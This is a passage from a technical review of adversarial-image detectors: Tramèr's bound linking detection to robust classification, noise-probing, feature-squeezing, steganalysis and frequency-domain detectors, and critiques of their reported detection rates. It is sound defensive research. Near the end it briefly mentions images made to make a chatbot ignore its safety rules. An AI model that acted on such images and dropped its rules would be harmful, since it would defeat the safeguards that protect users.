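| Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 (Roth and colleagues) | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
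| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The noise-probing detector of Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed the check, which shows only that its claim is not surprising. Whether it passes depends on which of their tests one uses. On their most accurate CIFAR-10 network, the rates against a fixed attack would imply a robust accuracy of 95% and fail the check, while the rates against an attacker who knew the detector imply 63%. This difference illustrates Tramèr's main explanation for the implausible claims, that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as covering all attacks.

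Robust classifiers have improved since then. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack at 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images. By this standard, any claim well above 74% for a detector at 16/255 would imply a record for robust classification. RobustBench does not rank CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255, but the leading network's accuracy there should lie between its two figures, so the 90% in Tramèr's example may be less far-fetched than it was. The standard also varies by task. *VanillaBench* tested robust networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and they scored between 16% and 54% at 8/255.

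In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues describe the leading network, which they trained on 300 million synthetic images. They predict that accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90% no matter how much computing power researchers use. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer looked like their original class. If no classifier can exceed 90% at 8/255, the theorem implies that no detector can exceed 90% at 16/255.

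### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to worst-case attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the images from one fixed attack doesn't contradict it, even if that detection rate would imply an implausible classifier, because the detector may fail on perturbations that this attack never produces. Such a detector can still be useful against people who use only that attack.

The theorem also allows detection to be somewhat easier than classification, since the detector covers perturbations twice as large. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. Tramèr cites guaranteed accuracies of 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

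The biggest gap is computing time. With 8/255 as the detector's budget, the search may have to examine about 10 to the power 2,931 images, which differ by up to four levels in each of 3,072 values, so nobody could run such a classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector, even if no practical classifier is equally robust.

Tramèr doubts that allowing slow computation would make robust classification easy. The construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no new training data, whereas the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but still do much worse on attacked test images. However, he acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at classification time would help, and that researchers have constructed artificial tasks in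 which robust classification requires enormous amounts of computation.

The theorem does not cover patches because its proof requires a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, lacks this property because two small patches in opposite corners do not make one patch of twice the size. Tramèr also leaves open whether randomness at classification time can make a system more robust. The theorem extends to detectors that use random noise, including noise probing, but it does not establish how much robustness the noise can add.

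## Tests against fixed attacks: adding noise and watching the classifier

Noise probing works well against many attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector caught 93.8% to 99.9% of PGD images, with false alarm rates below 2%. Later detectors measure the classifier's reaction to noise in other ways, and their detection rates vary much more, from nearly 100% down to 52% in one test. Much of this variation seems to depend on how far an attack pushes the image past the decision boundary.

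### Measuring changes in the logits

Counting changed labels would miss many confident errors, so Roth and colleagues measure how much of its lead over each other class the predicted class loses:

gₖ(x) = [z_y(x) − zₖ(x)] − average of [z_y(x + η) − zₖ(x + η)]

Here y is the class the classifier predicts for the incoming image x, k is any other class, z stands for the logits and η for the noise. The test has five steps:

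1. The detector makes many copies of the image, adds different noise to each and runs them all through the classifier.
2. It computes the loss of lead, gₖ, for every class k other than y.
3. It standardises each gₖ by subtracting the average loss for clean images of class y and dividing by the standard deviation. Each pair of classes has its own average and standard deviation, because classifiers confuse some pairs more easily than others.
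4. It flags the image if any standardised loss reaches the threshold for that pair of classes.
5. To correct the label, it picks the class whose standardised loss exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture the logits 9 for dog, 5 for cat and 1 for frog. The invented figures below show what the detector might find.

| Other class | Lead of "dog" without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss | Usual loss for clean dogs | Standard deviation | Standardised loss |
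|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.25 |
| Frog | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 3 for both pairs, the detector flags the picture and changes the label to "cat". "Dog" still leads by 2 on average after the noise, so a detector that counted changed labels might well have missed the attack.

Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on a separate set of clean and attacked images, aiming for the highest detection rate with less than 1% false alarms. They used several types and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each, and combined the results by vote. Using one well-chosen type of noise and fewer copies worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster.

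The table gives their results. The PGD attacks used an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, except in the row marked L2.

| Images | Network | Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | PGD | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer | PGD | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer | PGD | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer | PGD, L2 | 96.1% | 1.0% |
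| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | PGD | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | PGD | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | PGD | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | PGD | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | PGD | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The detection rate hardly varied when PGD ran for between 10 and 1,000 steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack was harder to detect than it first appears from the table, because Roth and colleagues allowed up to 5% false alarms in the two L2 tests. If 100 out of 10,000 images were adversarial, the detector would raise about 99 correct alarms and 20 false ones at the WideResNet rates, but about 92 correct and 475 false at the Carlini-Wagner rates.

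The test can also correct many of the labels that an attack changes. Roth and colleagues got the best results by training a small additional classifier on the standardised losses of PGD images. With this correction, the WideResNet's accuracy under PGD rose from 2.6% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. The correction worked less well against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not used in training. Under that attack, the 7-layer network's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on clean images fell by about four percentage points.

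### Overconfidence and sensitivity to noise

The formula for gₖ uses the label's lead without noise and its average lead with noise, so an image can get a high score in two ways. The label may have an unusually large lead without noise, which is a sign of overconfidence, or an unusually small or even negative average lead with noise, which is a sign of sensitivity. The invented figures below illustrate both.

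| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| PGD, run for a fixed number of steps | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 2.0 |

PGD makes the classifier overconfident, giving the wrong class a larger lead than the top class usually has on clean images. Adding noise then removes an unusually large part of that lead, even if the predicted label doesn't change. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop when the wrong class is barely ahead, so checking for overconfidence doesn't detect them. But their images are so close to the decision boundary that noise tends to change the predicted class, usually to the true one.

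An attack could produce a wrong label with an ordinary lead over the other labels and ordinary stability under noise, and the detector would then score the image like a clean one. Standard attacks aren't designed to do this, since it doesn't help fool the classifier, but an attacker who knows how the detector works has good reason to try.

The test would fail on a linear classifier, where gₖ is always zero, and it seems to rely on the narrow cones described in the previous section.

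Detectors can be good at catching one kind of attack and poor at catching another. Roth and colleagues compared their results with published figures for Feature Squeezing, a detector that smooths an image or reduces its number of colours and then checks whether the classifier's output changes. On CIFAR-10, Feature Squeezing caught 100% of Carlini-Wagner images but only 55% of PGD images, with a false alarm rate below 5% in both cases. Its developers suspected that it works better against small perturbations. The two detectors protected different networks, so the comparison is rough.

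### Relative changes in confidence

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, need only the classifier's probabilities, which makes their detector easier to add to an existing system. For each noisy copy, they compute the relative fall in the probability p of the predicted class:

r = (p(x) − p(x + η)) / p(x)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, r is 0.33. The CIFAR-10 tests used 50 noisy copies of each image. The detector sorts the values of r and records 17 percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of five. A second classifier, trained on clean images and images from one attack, then uses those percentiles to decide whether the image looks suspicious.

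Huang and colleagues use the flat-boundary model to explain how far from a boundary this method works. If a boundary is 2.05 standard deviations of the noise away, each noisy copy has a 2% chance of crossing it, and the chance that at least one of 50 copies crosses is about 64%. With noise of strength 0.05, that distance is about 0.10. In their CIFAR-10 test, detection remained effective for perturbations with an L2 size up to about 0.1, then declined as the perturbations grew.

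Their results also show that a high AUC can be misleading. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 0.957, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it caught only 77.1% of the attacked images. Retraining the classifier on noisy images raised the detection rate to 98.7%, because adding noise to clean images then changed the classifier's output less. The retraining lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy by one to three percentage points.

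The retrained version caught 91.2% of BIM images and 98.5% of FGSM images, both made with an L∞ budget of 0.001. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this budget is about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file. The usual budget, 8/255, is about 31 times larger. These two rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects the attacks that most other papers use.

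A detector trained on one attack often caught images made with another. When trained on BIM, the detector caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images. The rate fell to 83.7% when Huang and colleagues adjusted the Carlini-Wagner attack so that the classifier gave the wrong labels an average probability of 0.97 instead of 0.73. Across 49 combinations of training attack and test attack, detection rates ranged from 72% to 100%.

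### Noise together with distance to the boundary

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines noise with a second test. Random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, yet a gradient attack can change it in very few steps. The method flags an image as suspicious if it lacks either property.

The first test adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image and sums the changes in all the class probabilities. The second runs two gradient attacks on the image, one aimed at a particular class and one that accepts any new label, and counts the steps each takes to change the label. The detector flags the image if the noise changes the probabilities too much or if either attack needs too many steps.

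Against fixed attacks, most of the detection comes from the noise test. Yu and colleagues found that attacked ImageNet pictures reacted much more strongly to noise than clean ones, but both needed about the same number of steps to reach another label. They added the second test, which counts these steps, mainly to catch attacked images made to resist noise, since making them resistant tends to move them further from the boundary.

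The table gives detection rates for 1,000 ImageNet images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Both attacks used an L∞ budget. A budget of 0.03 is slightly less than 8/255.

| Detector | PGD, budget 0.03 | Carlini-Wagner, budget 0.03 | PGD, budget 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 97.6% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 57.0% |
| Feature Squeezing | 66.9% | 30.4% | 57.2% | 1.4% |

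In this test, Yu and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss function but let the attack continue past the boundary, within the budget, and they note that it pushed images much further into the wrong class. This may also explain why Feature Squeezing did so badly against an attack it had caught every time on CIFAR-10.

A larger budget made detection harder in this test, whereas Roth and colleagues found weaker attacks harder to detect. They weakened PGD by reducing its budget or deleting random parts of the perturbation. Both findings can be true. A very weak attack gives the wrong label only a modest lead, so there is less for noise to remove. An attack with a large budget can move the image so far into the wrong class that noise of a fixed strength has little effect. The weaker attacks also fooled the classifier less often, so accuracy after correction stayed roughly constant in Roth and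 colleagues' test.

The method transfers poorly to CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for their ImageNet network, and its clean images were relatively further from the boundary. They advise against using the detector when clean images lack the two properties it tests for.

### Noise inside the network

Noise can also go into the network instead of the image. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that first classifies the image normally, then repeats the calculation while ignoring a random selection of the network's weights. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities. A very small total means the image is probably clean, and a very large one means it is probably an attack. If the total falls in between, the detector repeats the noisy calculation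 and averages the results. *DNNShield* (2022), by the same researchers, describes the method at greater length. Its detector treats an image as clean if the result is still unclear after the maximum number of passes, four or eight.

The main innovation is to add more noise when the classifier is confident and less when it is unsure. No fixed amount suits every image, because noise strong enough to change a confident wrong prediction also changes predictions on clean images that the classifier was unsure about. In one experiment on ImageNet, using enough fixed noise to catch most attacks led to about 80% of clean images being flagged too. Adjusting the noise to the classifier's confidence worked much better, because predictions for clean images that the classifier confidently recognises usually stay the same under the extra noise.

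Samavatian and colleagues tested their detector against 14 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, a related attack that favours changing fewer pixel values. They report average detection rates of 86% and 88% on the ImageNet networks VGG16 and ResNet50, both with 6% false alarms. The unweighted averages of the 14 rates they list are about 90% and 94%, so their averages may weight the attacks unequally. The detector's advantage over Feature Squeezing was largest when the classifier was confident in its wrong answer. Against one high-confidence version of EAD on VGG16, the detector caught 93% of images, while Feature Squeezing caught 4%.

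*HASI* and *DNNShield* list the same detection rates, so they do not confirm each other independently. Neither paper tests FGSM or PGD. Samavatian and colleagues justify this by saying that other defences, such as adversarial training, can overcome the earlier attacks. That is optimistic, since Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half of the PGD images.

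### A 2026 test on medical images

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) applied noise probing to radiology, where an attacker might want a scan of a tumour to pass as healthy. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, they trained three networks to separate healthy from diseased cases in three image collections, then attacked the test images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool.

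Their detector is simpler than the earlier ones and needs no additional trained network. The classifier outputs a single number between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The detector adds Gaussian noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in this output. It flags the image if the median change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes in clean images.

The method caught 94.8% of attacked images with a 3.0% false alarm rate, averaged over all 36 combinations of network, image collection and attack. The table lists the detection rate and then the false alarm rate for each network, averaged over the four attacks.

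| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI scans | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Average detection rates varied little between attacks, from 93.1% for FGSM to 95.6% for PGD. Rates for single combinations ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs, to 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain scans. The highest rate is probably the source of the "up to 99.8% ACC" in the paper's summary, but it is the detection rate for the best of 36 cases rather than an overall accuracy.

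Several choices made detection easier. BIM and PGD stopped as soon as the label changed, so their images probably lay close to the classifier's decision boundary, and the test gives little evidence about detecting errors the classifier makes with high confidence. The best noise strength was 0.01 for DeepFool and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the other attacks, but a hospital would not know which attack to expect. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also appear to have compared noise strengths on the same images they used for the final results, which tends to overstate a detector's performance.

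They also left out images that the network already got wrong and attacks that failed to change the label. The second group was sometimes large, as FGSM changed the label of only 71% of images, and DeepFool succeeded on 62.6% with the InceptionV3 networks. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, because these attacks cause none, but less so if the hospital wants to know whether somebody is tampering with its scans.

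For one setting, ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, the paper also gives results that include failed attacks. The detector caught 86.1% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 3.0%, compared with 99.1% in the table. Failed attacks explain only part of the drop, because the 86.1% also covers images that the network misclassified before any attack. The detection rate was 93.8% among images the network classified correctly and 98.0% among those it classified with high confidence, but the high-confidence group contained only 429 of the 624 test images.

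### Attacks missing from the tests

The most important omission is that none of these detectors was tested against patches as a fixed attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that their method would resist patches less well, since a little noise hardly changes a patch. They add that a person would easily see a patch on an X-ray. This is less reassuring for road signs, where people are used to stickers, or for any system whose images nobody checks.

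The tests also leave out rotations and warps, universal perturbations, and images from generative models. The later studies could have included AutoAttack, which appeared after the 2019 ones, but didn't. Masking and cropping are missing too, though there is much better evidence that people use them in the field than that they use gradient attacks.

Two of the studies tested sparse attacks, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues' detector caught 98.4% of JSMA images when it was trained on JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. A version trained on FGSM caught only 79% in one case and 52% in another when the JSMA images came from substitute networks. The lowest detection rate Samavatian and colleagues report for a fixed attack is 67%, against an attack that also limits the number of changed pixels.

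Two other studies apply similar ideas to new kinds of system. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces random noise with three slight alterations of the image and measures how a model that links images with text responds to each. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tries to detect attacks on deepfake detectors. Using only the detectors' responses to Gaussian noise gave an AUC of 0.890 in one case and 0.682 in another, at different noise strengths. Combining these with responses to other image changes raised the AUC to between 0.97 and 0.98.

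The deepfake study also shows that a detector can do well in one test and much worse on other images. In the original test, the combined detector raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fake images. On a separate set of 24,404 images, the false alarm rate was 6.7% for lightly compressed images and 87.2% for the most heavily compressed ones.

### Reading a detection rate

A detection rate measured against a fixed attack applies only to that attack, with the settings and network used in the test. Such a test can still be an easy way to identify a weak detector, because one that misses ordinary PGD images is unlikely to catch more sophisticated attacks.

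A detection rate measured against one fixed attack is better treated as an upper limit than a lower one, because other attacks, or the same attack with a larger budget, may be detected less often. An attacker who can choose among several attacks will prefer the one that the detector misses most often, so the lowest rate in a table matters more than the average. For Yu and colleagues' detector, with a budget of 0.1 and 5% false alarms, the lowest rate is 57%, even though neither attack in the test was designed to evade the detector.

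## Tests against fixed attacks: looking for foreign noise in the image

A detector can look for noise that an attacker has added to an image, instead of adding noise of its own. A photograph consists of content, such as edges and textures, and grain from the camera's sensor. An attacker calculates the perturbation from a network's behaviour, so it won't necessarily resemble either. Some detectors try to remove the perturbation and check whether the classifier's output changes. Others measure it directly and may not need the classifier.

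Removing the perturbation and measuring it have both caught well over 90% of attacked images in favourable tests. Removal tends to work best when the perturbation is faint, while measurement works best when it is strong. How well a trained detector works also depends on which attack produced its training examples.

### Removing the noise and comparing the results

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, reduce the number of brightness levels in an image, smooth it if it is detailed, and flag it if the label changes. A handwritten digit is still readable in pure black and white, but most photographs would lose too much. The detector therefore adjusts the treatment to the image's entropy, which measures how varied its pixel values are:

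H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally often has an entropy of 8. The detector keeps two levels if the entropy is below 4, four if it is between 4 and 5, and six if it is higher. It smooths only the images in the last group.

Liang and colleagues chose these settings using only FGSM images, then tested the detector on three attacks. It caught 95.0% of 21,673 attacked images, with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. The paper's headline F1 score of 96.39% combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Half of the test images carried an attack, so that share would be much lower in use, where attacks would be rarer.

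Handwritten digits made up four-fifths of the test, so the averages are a poor guide to performance on photographs. The results look worse when the paper's counts are added up separately for digits and photographs. The ImageNet photographs came from only three classes (zebras, pandas and cabs).

| Images | Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | FGSM, budgets 0.1 to 0.4 | 94.8% | 1.1% |
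| Digits | Carlini-Wagner | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | FGSM, budget 1/255 | 89.6% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet | FGSM, budget 2/255 | 78.9% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 95.8% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 3.1% |

Doubling the FGSM budget on photographs to 2/255 lowered the score by more than ten percentage points. That is still only a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

Rounding suits digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding 0.3 to a value of 0.1 leaves it below 0.5, so it still rounds to black. But photographs contain many values close to a rounding threshold. With six equal intervals, a shift of 2/255 pushes about 4.7% of evenly spread values into the next interval, and each of those then moves by a sixth of the full range. The average change is still 2/255, so in a linear classifier, rounding would leave the attack's average effect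 unchanged. On photographs, rounding probably works much as random noise does, by disturbing the attack's finely fitted pattern.

### Feature squeezing and the 55% result

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a detector used as a comparison for several noise-probing methods, uses class probabilities instead of labels. It makes several simplified copies of an image and, for each copy, adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The largest total is the suspicion score, which runs from 0 to 2. For CIFAR-10 it used three copies: one with fewer colours, one smoothed with a 2 by 2 median filter, and one smoothed by averaging similar-looking patches from a wider area.

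The detector's threshold was set using only clean images, with a target of fewer than 5% false alarms. The detector caught 98.2% of successful attacks on handwritten digits with a 4.0% false alarm rate, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 with a 4.9% rate, and 85.9% on ImageNet with an 8.3% rate.

The CIFAR-10 average conceals large differences between attacks. Where the table gives a range, the attack aimed for two different target labels.

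| Attack | Average L∞ size | Average L2 size | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.012–0.014 | 0.446–0.527 | 98.1–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.034–0.042 | 0.288–0.358 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.650–0.712 | 2.103–2.530 | 98.1–100% |
| JSMA | 0.896–0.904 | 4.954–5.488 | 83.7–88.5% |

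Roth and colleagues quote the 55% as a result for PGD, but it comes from BIM. Xu, Evans and Qi's suggested explanation is that larger perturbations are harder to catch. This is plausible for FGSM but doesn't fit BIM. BIM's perturbations were smaller in both norms than those of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, which the detector caught almost every time.

The FGSM results on photographs suggest that the size of the perturbation matters within a single attack, but its form matters too. The sparse attacks made by far the largest changes, yet the median filter alone caught between 84% and 100% of them, because it deletes isolated odd pixels however bright they are. Reducing the number of colours caught fewer than 40% of them at any setting. Why BIM does so well remains unexplained. The 55% figure is imprecise because the test included only about 50 images per attack.

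A detector that measures how much squeezing changes the probabilities can miss an attack that stops exactly at the decision boundary. Suppose the right and wrong labels each have a probability of 50%. Even if squeezing restores the right label with complete certainty, the probabilities change by a total of only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14. A detector that compared the labels before and after squeezing could catch this image.

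Detection rates also depend heavily on the false alarm rate. To compare their detector with MagNet, which denoises images with an autoencoder, Xu, Evans and Qi lowered their false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%. Their detection rate fell from 84.5% to 61.9%, which was still higher than MagNet's 50.5%. On handwritten digits, at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, MagNet detected 95.6% and their detector 78.8%.

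### Filters from the search for hidden messages

Steganography hides a message in a picture by changing pixels slightly, and steganalysis tries to detect such changes. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, noticed how similar this is to finding a perturbation and borrowed one of the field's simplest tools. It predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

prediction = ½ × (sum of the four side neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four corner neighbours)

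The residual is the pixel's actual value minus the prediction. The detector averages the residuals over the image, dividing each by roughly 5 + σ², where σ² is the variance of the neighbours. This gives less weight to busy areas, where prediction is unreliable.

The invented patches below show the calculation for the middle pixel. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and slashes separate the rows. The attacker has raised or lowered the brightness of each pixel in the second patch by 8, and raised every pixel in the third by 8.

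| Patch | Pixels | Prediction | Residual | Variance | Weighted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sky | 120 121 122 / 121 122 123 / 122 123 124 | 122 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sky with mixed changes | 128 113 130 / 113 130 115 / 130 131 116 | 110 | 20 | 61.5 | 0.30 |
| Sky with even changes | 128 129 130 / 129 130 131 / 130 131 132 | 130 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Clean diagonal edge | 40 40 40 / 40 40 200 / 40 200 200 | 160 | −120 | 6,000 | −0.02 |

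For the second patch, half the sum of the side neighbours is 236 and a quarter of the sum of the corners is 126, so the prediction is 110. The clean edge has a residual six times as large, but after weighting it counts about one-fifteenth as much. The third patch is altered as heavily as the second, but the filter misses the change completely because the neighbours have changed in the same way.

Schöttle and colleagues tested the detector on handwritten digits attacked with PGD. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, which produced no false alarms in their tests. When the target was an ordinary network, the detector caught none of the attacks at a budget of 0.05, 52.9% at 0.10, 98.2% at 0.15 and all of them from 0.20 upwards. A budget of 0.05 is already larger than 8/255 (about 0.03), the standard budget for colour photographs.

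When attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, the detector caught only 4.7% at a budget of 0.30 and reached 98.5% only at a budget of about 0.45. The perturbations that fooled this network changed more pixels in a uniform way, like the third patch. Schöttle and colleagues also expect their filter to miss attacks that alter large connected areas, which would include many patches.

### Many filters and a trained detector

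Later steganalysis methods use many filters at once. The steganalysis rich model, for example, applies 30 basic filters, rounds the residuals to a few values and counts how often each combination of values occurs in neighbouring positions (co-occurrence counts). In a clean image of the sky, most neighbouring pairs of residuals might be (0, 0). If an attack makes pairs such as (2, −2) common, the counts will show the change, even though the residuals still average zero.

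Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, keep three of the rich model's filters and let a neural network learn the rest. One half of the network receives the colour image and the other the filtered residuals. A final stage combines the two and classifies the image as adversarial or clean. The detector doesn't use the classifier it protects, so an operator can use it with a commercial system whose workings are secret.

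The detector is based on the idea that attacks increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. The sum of these differences averaged 342 for clean CIFAR-10 images, 375 after BIM, 424 after PGD and 483 after FGSM. BIM increased the sum least, and the detector missed it most often.

The detector was trained on PGD images made for one network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested on other attacks and other networks. The table gives some of the detection rates.

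| Images | Network used to make the attack | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same as in training | 99.9% | 99.8% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 95.4% | 99.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same as in training | 99.6% | 98.6% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet152 | 99.8% | 100% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet | Same as in training (VGG16) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 77.6% |
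| ImageNet | InceptionNetV3 | 70.7% | 98.4% | 50.7% |

The detector recognised PGD images wherever they came from but was less reliable on attacks it hadn't seen. Detection also depends heavily on the attack used for training. When Gao and colleagues trained the ImageNet detector on BIM instead, it caught only 64% to 70% of the images from each attack, including BIM.

Stronger perturbations were easier to detect. The PGD-trained detector's detection rate on ImageNet fell from 99.8% to 70.2% when PGD's budget was reduced from 8/255 to 2/255. The filters contribute most when the perturbation is faint. Over the same reduction, the rate fell from 92.4% to 31.0% for a version given only the colour image, but from 99.8% to 88.8% for one given only the residuals.

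Gao and colleagues report detection rates and AUCs but no false alarm rates. Their figures still imply a minimum. In one ImageNet test, the detection rate was 98.8% and the AUC was 0.946. Raising the false alarm rate above its actual value f cannot lower the detection rate, so the AUC must be at least 0.988 × (1 − f). Therefore f was at least 4%, meaning the detector wrongly flagged at least 4% of the clean images in that test.

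### Traces in the frequency spectrum

A Fourier transform breaks an image down into broad and fine waves, which frequency triggers alter. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Photographs contain mostly broad waves, so anything added to the fine ones is easier to detect.

The transform can also gather a faint but regular pattern into one large number. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale image by 8 brightness levels, alternating up and down in a checkerboard. All 1,024 changes add up in the finest wave, which gains a magnitude of 8,192. If the signs are random, each wave typically gains only about 256. Real perturbations are less regular than a checkerboard, but any concentration in certain waves will show up in the same way. A smooth perturbation is harder to find because it adds to the broad waves, which are already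 strong.

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained a simple classifier on the magnitudes of the input image's waves, and it could detect three common attacks. A second version also uses the phases of feature maps (the outputs of the network's inner layers). It had higher detection rates than competing detectors on five attacks, but it needs access to the inside of the network.

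AutoAttack also leaves traces of this kind. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) examined its perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network and found systematic changes in the frequency spectrum, though nothing obvious in the pixels. Those changes may come mostly from the PGD-style part of AutoAttack. Square Attack's stripes and blocks should produce a different spectrum.

### A 2025 detector and attacks it had not seen

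*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a detector small enough for a phone or camera. It reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe the frequency spectrum, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes between pixels, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A simple classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 adjustable weights then uses these numbers to label the image as normal or adversarial.

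They tested the detector on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of attacked ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9% when training and testing used the same attack, and between 86.2% and 99.6% when the test attack was not used in training. Two competing detectors averaged 83% to 86% on attacks not used in training.

The transfer was uneven. Detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner images were 98% to 99% accurate on PGD but only 86% to 90% accurate on DAmageNet. (Yang and colleagues state that they kept DAmageNet out of training, yet their results include detectors trained on it.)

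Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, but one can partly separate them in the worst case, the DAmageNet test. Half of the test images were clean, so the detector's 86.2% accuracy means that its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 28%. On the attack it was trained on, the same detector had a combined rate of 1%. If the clean images were similar in both tests, nearly all of the extra errors were missed attacks, and the detector missed more than a quarter of the DAmageNet images.

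The detector's AUC on DAmageNet was still 99.2%, so it ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly, but a threshold that worked for Carlini-Wagner images was too high for DAmageNet. An operator could correct this only by using examples of the new attack or by setting the threshold from clean images alone, as Feature Squeezing does.

Yang and colleagues also tested images designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a perturbation limit of 16/255 to 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. As with Gao and colleagues' detector, stronger perturbations were easier to detect.

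### Image size and compression

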